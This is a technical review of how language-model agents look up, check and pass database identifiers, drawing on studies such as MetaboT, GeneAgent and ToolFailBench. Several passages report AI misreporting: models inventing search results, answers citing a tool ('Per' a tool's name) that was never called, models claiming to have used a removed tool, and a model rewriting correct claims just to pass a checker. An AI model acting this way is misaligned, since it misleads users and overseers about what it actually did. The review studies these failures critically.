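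A search can also find a real record for the wrong thing. In Polat and colleagues' main comparison, RAG received correct records from the test's reference data. They also tried a more realistic version that had to find the records itself. It found all 141 molecules by name, but only 27 of 127 crystals. For crystals, it searched by chemical formula and took the most stable form. When a prompt asked about rutile, a form of titanium dioxide with space group 136, the search returned space group 141, which belongs to anatase, another form. As with aspirin and its sodium salt, a more specific search would have avoided the mistake, and the correction system did search for the named form.

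A correct answer can also differ from the reference value. The program flagged 116 band gaps (the energy an electron in a material needs before it can carry current), but 107 of them were correct. The models had given values measured in experiments, while the database held calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. When Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6 percent to zero. A system that automatically corrected these answers would have replaced measured values with less accurate ones. The old identifier of a merged record can cause the same kind of false alarm.

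### Correct facts and wrong final answers

At first, correcting individual facts didn't help with larger tasks. Polat and colleagues wrote 52 questions whose answers depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. The models answered 83 percent correctly without correction and 80 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the flags concerned facts that the models had mentioned in passing, and 203 of the 205 flags that the researchers examined had no bearing on the answer. Correcting the formula also didn't prevent mistakes in the arithmetic that followed. Because each flag made the model write a new answer, 8 percent of the correct answers became wrong.

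Polat and colleagues then had the software calculate the answer from the verified fact and give it to the model if the model's answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90 percent. Most of the gain came from Qwen, which improved from 73 to 100 percent, while DeepSeek fell slightly from 96 to 92 percent. The software was now answering the question itself, and the model mainly had to report the result. This works for molar mass, which has a simple formula, but many questions can't be answered by a calculation programmed in advance.

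### Asking the model to check itself

A simpler option is to ask the model to review its own answer without any tools. Polat and colleagues found that this didn't help. The error rates for formulas and space groups changed by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, the error rate rose from 31 to 38 percent, because the models fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong.

They also tried a more structured method called Chain-of-Verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and then revises the draft. This takes four model calls per answer, but the results were hardly better:

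| Kind of claim | Wrong without checking | Wrong after Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formulas | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space groups | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energies | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The last figure includes a correction for minus signs that the program had misread. The results are probably weak because a model that never learned a value can't recover it by reasoning about it again. The same limit would apply to opaque identifiers. Models are also poor at detecting when a name doesn't match a molecule.

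Repeated attempts can help when a value was in the model's training data but the model reproduces it unreliably. Generating eight answers and selecting one reduced the error rate for formation energies to 21 percent, compared with 24 percent for correction. It cost an estimated $212, compared with $46.

A separate language model can also judge the answers. For molecular formulas, a judge without tools found 71 percent of the errors, and 86 percent of its flags were correct. The rule-based program found 92 percent of the errors in the same answers, but only 51 percent of its flags were correct. Its mistaken flags did little damage because the program also supplied the correct formula, so a model that had answered correctly usually kept its answer.

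### GeneAgent

Other systems let a language model do the checking but give it database records to check against. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names the biological process that a set of genes has in common. GPT-4 first proposes a name and explains the genes' roles. A checking agent, also based on GPT-4, splits this text into separate claims and uses the gene symbols to query 18 databases. It marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and GPT-4 then revises its answer.

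In one example, GPT-4 alone described a set of 27 mouse genes as "MAPK/ERK pathway regulation". GeneAgent gave the expected name, "Rap1 signaling pathway". That name came from KEGG, which is also one of GeneAgent's databases. In the main tests, the team blocked the databases that contained the reference names, but they don't describe doing so for this example. The result may therefore show only that GeneAgent looked up the name.

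The main tests covered 1,106 gene sets. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each proposed name matched the reference name in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST (cancer proteins) | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average gains were small, but GeneAgent produced 15 perfect matches and GPT-4 alone produced three.

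The agent extracted 15,903 claims and could check nearly all of them. It labeled 84 percent as supported, 1 percent as partially supported and 8 percent as refuted. It gave no clear verdict on the remaining 7 percent. Human reviewers examined 132 claims from ten gene sets and judged 92 percent of the agent's decisions correct.

The reviewers behind the 92 percent figure judged whether each decision followed from the evidence the agent had retrieved, not whether it was biologically right. A decision based on the wrong database could therefore count as correct. Wang and colleagues found that the agent sometimes rejected a correct name because its databases lacked the relevant information, and sometimes approved a wrong name after consulting an unsuitable database.

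### When the checker is a language model

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) looked more closely at the mistakes a language model makes as a checker. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, compared each claim with passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the checker rejected. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search methods and reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected in the first round.

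| What the review found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guidelines | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the claims the checker rejected were wrong. The checker had the right documents but often misjudged whether a passage contradicted a claim. Its results also varied between runs. A single run caught only 36 to 41 percent of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent.

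Only 1.7 percent of the system's final answers contained a genuine error, but correction had introduced 17 of the 49 wrong claims that remained. In some cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 changed it to pass the check.

Ordinary software can check an identifier against a database record by testing whether the two strings are the same. A language model is more useful for deciding whether the text refers to the entity in that record.

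### Checking queries against a schema

A label check can't show whether a correct identifier is in the right place in a database query. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested checks that compare a query with the graph's ontology, which serves as its schema. For example, if the ontology allows only people to have birth dates, a query for a city's birth date must be wrong.

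Researchers deliberately put errors into correct queries for UniProt. They then compared two sets of rules, one from UniProt's own ontology and one that software had derived from patterns in the data.

| Error in the query | Query returned nothing | UniProt's ontology caught it | Rules from the data caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Replaced by something of a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
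| Replaced by another entity of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning, such as a maximum instead of a minimum | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The third row corresponds to a typical misassigned identifier, such as one protein's number used for another. Both sets of rules missed nearly all these errors because the two entities can have the same kinds of relation. More than half of these queries also returned results, so checking for empty results wouldn't have caught those mistakes either.

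Orzechowski and colleagues also tested the rules on real answers from seven models. UniProt's ontology flagged 18.9 percent of the wrong answers and 16.8 percent of the correct ones, so its flags were hardly more informative than random ones. One reason is that a published ontology may not match the data. For example, UniProt's ontology specifies decimal numbers for a property called "maximum", but all 139 of the property's values are whole numbers. The rules derived from the data flagged only 3.5 percent of the correct answers, but they also flagged only 8.2 percent of the wrong ones.

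When the agents received a specific message about a problem flagged using UniProt's ontology, they corrected 28 percent of the flagged wrong answers and made 1 percent of the flagged correct answers wrong. The false alarms therefore did little direct harm here, although each one required an extra attempt.

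## How agents decide which lookup to call, and how that fails

A lookup tool helps only if the system calls it and gives it the right input. In MetaboT, language models make both decisions, so a query can have a wrong or missing identifier even when every tool works.

### One question through MetaboT's agents

The question "What bioactive compounds are found in Tabernaemontana coffeoides?" passes through five agents in MetaboT. The table is based on the description by Bekbergenova and colleagues and a diagram in *MetaboT Overview*, the documentation from HolobiomicsLab, which developed the system.

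| Agent | Receives | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The user's question and any files | Decides whether the question is new or follows up on an earlier answer | A new question, to the validator |
| Validator | The question | Compares it with the graph's schema and checks that the plant is in a local file | A valid question, to the supervisor |
| Supervisor | The valid question | Picks out names that need identifiers | The plant's name, to the entity-lookup agent |
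| Entity lookup | The plant's name | Chooses a lookup tool (here TaxonResolver) and checks the match against the question | Q15376858, back to the supervisor |
| Query writer | The question and Q15376858 | Adds the schema and calls a tool that writes and runs the SPARQL query | The results, to the supervisor |

If the validator judges a question invalid, it returns feedback to the user and the process stops before any entity lookup. The supervisor follows guidelines and worked examples in its prompt, but it can still send a question to the query writer without calling the entity-lookup agent first.

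The query writer mainly prepares the input for its tool, which makes a separate call to a language model to write the SPARQL. The tool saves the results in a file. If the question, query and results together exceed 6,000 tokens, the model doesn't receive the full results, but the user can open the file. A sixth agent, the interpreter, can summarise or plot the results.

When a query fails or returns nothing, MetaboT's query tool retries once. It finds the parts of the schema related to that query, retrieves one similar query from a stored collection, and prompts the model to rewrite the failed query. If the new query also returns nothing, MetaboT reports that the data don't appear to exist in the graph, even though the query may still be wrong. The retry can change relations, loosen conditions or alter identifiers, but the published description doesn't mention a new call to the entity-lookup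 agent.

### Results on 49 questions

To test MetaboT, Bekbergenova and colleagues wrote 50 questions with help from domain experts and paired each with a reference query. Their results include 49 of the questions. Language models compared MetaboT's queries with the references, and the researchers also checked the queries by hand. They did not test the interpreter's summaries.

| Setup | Correct queries | Share | 95% confidence interval | Average time |
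|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 4 of 49 | 8% | 3–19% | 10 seconds |
| MetaboT with GPT-4o mini | 6 of 49 | 12% | 6–24% | 36 seconds |
| MetaboT with GPT-4o | 41 of 49 | 84% | 71–91% | 80 seconds |

The Wilson intervals show how much chance alone could shift each score if the questions were a random sample. They don't cover the uncertainty from having experts choose the questions. The full system's lead is much too large to be luck, but the difference between four and six correct queries could easily be chance.

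Dividing the questions by difficulty leaves even smaller groups. These are the results for MetaboT with GPT-4o:

| Difficulty | Example | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | List the compounds in one plant species | 9 of 11 (82%) | 52–95% |
| Medium | Find plants with flavonoids above a certain molecular weight | 17 of 19 (89%) | 69–97% |
| High | Find compounds in maples that interact with certain human proteins and resemble known anti-inflammatory compounds | 15 of 19 (79%) | 57–91% |

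The intervals overlap so much that the test can't show whether difficulty affects MetaboT's accuracy. One more correct answer would have raised the score on easy questions by nine percentage points.

GPT-4o mini did better on hard questions than on easy ones. Bekbergenova and colleagues suggest that the weaker validator had more trouble approving the easy questions because they often don't name a specific entity. The validator often stopped the process before it reached the query writer. The low score therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4o mini is bad at using identifiers, because it often never received any. Its average time counts only the questions that reached every agent.

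With GPT-4o, MetaboT typically needed five to eight model calls and about 22,000 tokens to answer a question. Each answer cost between $0.041 and $0.092, with an average of $0.06. MetaboT took eight times as long as GPT-4o alone.

### Four types of error

Bekbergenova and colleagues found four main types of error:

- **Valid question rejected.** The validator turns away a question that the graph could answer, such as one about plant metabolites.
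- **Faulty query.** The model writes invalid SPARQL or uses a property that doesn't fit the type of entity.
- **Lookup never called.** The supervisor doesn't ask the entity-lookup agent for an identifier that the query needs.
- **Wrong lookup chosen.** The entity-lookup agent uses an unsuitable tool, such as TaxonResolver for a chemical.

Users can see the first error, because they get a refusal. The other three can produce an empty result, which MetaboT may report as missing data. Choosing the wrong lookup is especially hard to notice when the name exists in both databases, as with *Leishmania donovani*.

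For three of the 50 questions, the retry used a stored query identical to the reference query. This rescued one question, which the researchers then excluded from the score. The retry failed on the other two, mainly because the supervisor hadn't called the entity-lookup agent, according to Bekbergenova and colleagues. These appear to be two of the full system's eight failures.

A better retry would first check whether the system had looked up every named entity. If it hadn't, the question should go back to the entity-lookup agent before the model rewrites anything.

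### How much of the improvement came from lookups

GPT-4o alone had the question and the schema, but no identifiers, agents, lookup tools or second attempt. Since MetaboT added all of these at once, the test can't show how much of the 76-point improvement came from the lookups. The test didn't include a single model call with the correct identifiers in the prompt. If that had scored close to MetaboT's 84 percent, the agents would be adding little beyond finding the identifiers.

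Other evidence suggests that the lookups matter a lot. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, which didn't use a team of agents, RAG more than tripled GPT-4o's F1 score on Wikidata questions. But GPT-4o's queries in the MetaboT test also used the wrong properties, and looking up a plant or protein wouldn't fix that.

The reference queries may also have favoured MetaboT. To create them, the researchers ran the questions through MetaboT and corrected its queries by hand. The evaluators considered similarity to these references, so a correct query with a different structure could have seemed worse. The researchers also revised MetaboT's prompts between three rounds of evaluation to address problems they had found, so its accuracy on new questions could be lower.

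Bekbergenova and Nothias describe the 83.67 percent result as coming from a 50-question benchmark, but that percentage is 41 of 49. The excluded question matters less, because counting it as a failure would only lower the score to 82 percent (41 of 50).

The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4o alone on the hard questions, 0 and 9 percent. Nine percent isn't possible with 19 hard questions, since one correct answer would be 5 percent and two would be 11 percent. It matches one correct answer out of the 11 easy questions, so it may belong to that group.

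Bekbergenova and colleagues published MetaboT in the *Journal of Cheminformatics* in 2026, but its tests date from November 2024. The default model has since changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, so the published score wasn't measured on the current default setup. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but MetaboT's prompts were tuned to older models.

Changing one part of an agent can have unpredictable effects. Van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery*, gave seven models 17 chemistry tools, asked each model 26 questions five times, and compared three sets of instructions. Adding chemistry context and relevant examples improved the answers to some questions and worsened others. The effect also differed between models from the same family. GPT-4o graded the answers, so the scores depend partly on how it graded them.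 The results still suggest that developers should retest a system whenever they change its model.

### How often models skip a tool

Models released since GPT-4o also skip tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The models could choose whether to call a tool. The tools returned made-up values that contradicted what a model was likely to remember, so answers from memory were easy to recognise.

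| Model | No valid tool call | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Used the tool correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

Across the 19 models, the share of tasks without a valid tool call ranged from 11.8 to 28.5 percent. Apart from two Llama models, none ignored the result in more than 5.5 percent of tasks. Most models therefore used a result when they had one, and their main problem was getting one. The first column may include tasks in which a model attempted a call but wrote it incorrectly, because Soni counted only calls that the software could run.

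An agent that calls tools often may still use them badly. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool for 98 percent of the questions that didn't need one, yet made no valid call in about a fifth of the tasks that did. The test didn't cover database identifiers, and it left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may skip fewer lookups.

Two other models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, made no valid calls on tasks that needed a tool, although the software may have failed to recognise some of Mistral 7B's calls. Some of the models' answers still began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible values. Such answers look grounded to a reader, so a system should check its log of tool calls to confirm that a lookup took place.

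The same problem occurs outside benchmarks. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of problems that users and developers reported, describes a model that made up web search results instead of calling the search tool.

Some models use another tool when the right one is missing. In a case study from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a task about a student's financial aid required a tool that the researchers had removed. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had used the required one. Stronger models behaved better in a disaster-relief task with a missing tool. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. When a lookup service is offline, an agent must likewise choose whether to substitute another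 tool.

The harm from a skipped lookup depends partly on the type of identifier. *PRAXIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for biological research, reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 80 structured records without tools. Of the 30 drug records, 13 contained identifier errors, mostly because the model had linked a compound to the wrong database entry. The protein, CRISPR (gene editing) and omics (large-scale molecular data) records had no such errors, but there were only ten of each, so the true error rate for any one of these groups could still be above 20 percent.

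### Wrong tools and invented inputs

An agent can call the wrong tool or give the right one bad input. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems. The first includes calling a tool that doesn't exist or isn't relevant. The second includes adding an input that the tool doesn't accept, or filling in a value with no basis in the task. For example, if a protein lookup requires a species and the user hasn't named one, a model might enter "human" without asking.

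Agents seem to give tools bad input much more often than they choose the wrong tool. In tests with business software, *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) found that two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, chose the wrong tool in 3 percent and 1 percent of cases. But only 53 percent of Mistral Large's test cases and 35 percent of Llama's ran without any error. Inputs with the wrong type or value caused most of the errors that occurred when a tool ran. Agents may choose the wrong tool more often in MetaboT, where a name such as *Leishmania donovani* fits two of the four lookups.

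Software can prevent some of these errors by restricting what the model can write. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) compared two ways of calling tools across ten models. The models invented 3 tools when the provider's API enforced a list of tools and their inputs, and 34 when they read the list in their prompt and wrote calls as unrestricted JSON. The test prompts were designed to encourage mistakes, so these counts don't show how often models invent tools in normal use.

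All three invented tools under the stricter method came from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Under the looser method, every model made at least one kind of error, including Claude Opus 4.8, which gave eight inputs of the wrong type.

Iyer also tested a simple check that runs before each call. It rejects the call if the tool isn't on the list, if an input is missing or unknown, or if a value has the wrong type. The check stopped all of these errors, but it can't detect a valid call that is unsuitable. All four of MetaboT's lookup tools take a single piece of text, so the check would allow an unsuitable call such as sending *Leishmania donovani* to TaxonResolver.

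A check on the finished query is more likely to catch that mistake, because the graph's schema may not allow a taxon where the query needs a drug target. In Orzechowski and colleagues' tests, such rules caught more than half of the errors of this kind. MetaboT could also have the model state each entity's type before the lookup and let ordinary software choose the tool based on that type. The model could still get the type wrong, but its decision would be visible and easier to test.

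### Identifiers that change between steps

After TaxonResolver returns Q15376858, the identifier passes through the entity-lookup agent, the supervisor and the query writer to the model that writes the SPARQL. Any model that writes it out again can make a copying error.

Language models have no built-in copy function. They choose each token by how likely it seems, and *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee an exact copy of long data. Tokenisation can split numbers into several pieces, giving the model more chances to make a small mistake. Training for concision may also encourage a model to shorten or reorganise long, repetitive text.

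Models seem to have particular trouble copying repetitive strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on 1,000-character strings made by repeating a short pattern of the letters "a" and "b" and then changing some letters at random. An answer counted only if every character was right. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) compared random letters with repeated ones in strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times, always for strings with repeated letters.

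Most database identifiers, such as Q15376858 (nine characters) or an InChIKey (27), are far shorter than these strings and should be much easier to copy. SMILES strings are riskier because they can be long and repetitive. A fat molecule can contain several long carbon chains, each written as a row of Cs. If a model drops one C, the string usually remains valid but describes a different molecule. Long lists of short identifiers can also cause trouble, as Soares and colleagues found when they gave ChatGPT more than five species at once.

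Sometimes the model writes the right text but the software changes it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that the programming agent Claude Code had sent to a computer's command line. The software altered 12 percent of the commands that contained code, long text or escape sequences (special characters marked with a backslash). When it changed the backslashes, the wrong command ran without an error message in 81 percent of cases.

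This matters for chemistry because SMILES uses slashes and backslashes to show the arrangement of atoms around a double bond. The string `C/C=C\C` describes *cis*-2-butene, in which both ends lie on the same side of the double bond. Removing the backslash leaves `C/C=CC`, which is still valid but no longer specifies the arrangement, so it has a different InChIKey. MetaboT doesn't send its lookups through a command line, but an agent that runs RDKit that way could have this problem.

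Such errors are easy to blame on the model. Yang and colleagues found that 95 percent of failures were attributed to the language model in a review of the agents' recorded steps, although the software had caused more than half of them. To find the cause of a failure, developers need to record both the text the model wrote and the text the tool received.

Information can also disappear when one agent hands a task to another. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where the receiving agent got no task because the software added the user's message to the conversation too late. It also lists cases where one component didn't pass a required setting to the next. If an identifier disappeared this way, the query writer might supply one from memory, and the result would look the same as if the lookup had been skipped.

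### Making the lookup mandatory

The simplest way to prevent skipped lookups is to run them automatically instead of letting the model decide whether to call them. SPIRES does this by running its annotator on the phrases the model extracts. In MetaboT, software could send every extracted name to a lookup before the query writer starts. This would have prevented the two skipped lookups if the model had extracted the names correctly.

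Mandatory lookups waste time and money when the model doesn't need them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six models on tasks, only some of which required a tool. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether the model needed a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. Using its predictions reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent.

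That may be a good trade for simple arithmetic, but less so for opaque identifiers, because searching a local file usually takes little compute and one wrong digit can make the whole answer wrong. Models may also answer easy questions from memory. Van Weesep and colleagues found that models didn't always use their chemistry tools to count the rotatable bonds in ethene, a very simple molecule, although they answered correctly. A model that skips the lookup for a less familiar compound is much more likely to be wrong.

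Another approach lets the model decide when to search but rejects any identifier that no tool has returned. Yock and colleagues used this rule for medical codes, and Walter and Bast tried it with GRASP. The rule catches identifiers that the model produces from memory and most copying errors. It doesn't catch a query that leaves out a necessary identifier, or one that uses a real search result for the wrong entity. A system also needs to check that the query includes each entity the user named.

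### Passing identifiers by reference

A model can't miscopy an identifier it never has to write. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) distinguishes passing a value by copy, where the model receives the data as text, from passing it by reference, where the model receives a code that points to the data and stays short however large the data are. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, which work directly with objects in a running program instead of repeatedly converting them to text and back.

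For the plant question, the lookup software could store Q15376858 under the name `taxon_1`. The model would write `taxon_1` in its query, and the software would replace it with the identifier just before running the query. If the model wrote `taxon_7`, which doesn't exist, the software could stop with a clear error. PGMR's placeholders are similar, but PGMR has to search for each label after the model writes the query. Here the search is already complete, so `taxon_1` refers to exactly one record.

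Agents that write code don't need a special system to pass a result from one tool to the next, because they can store it in a variable. Van Weesep and colleagues compared these agents with ones that write each tool call separately in JSON. The code-writing agents scored 2.5 to 12.9 points higher out of 100 on average, depending on the model. They did much better on two questions about a molecule given as a SMILES string, but worse on a question about the molecular weight of caffeine. The researchers didn't test whether fewer copying errors caused the improvement.

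References can also make information easier to overlook. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on 158 questions that required a chemistry simulator, whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. The agents received each report either as prompt text cut to a fixed length or as a file they could open through a table of contents. They calculated the correct value about as often either way, but gave it as their answer less often when the report was in a file.

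If the software shows the model only references such as `taxon_1` and `taxon_2`, the model can easily choose the wrong plant, because nothing indicates what each reference stands for. Showing the accepted name, type and source beside each reference would let the model choose by meaning while the software handles the exact characters of each identifier.
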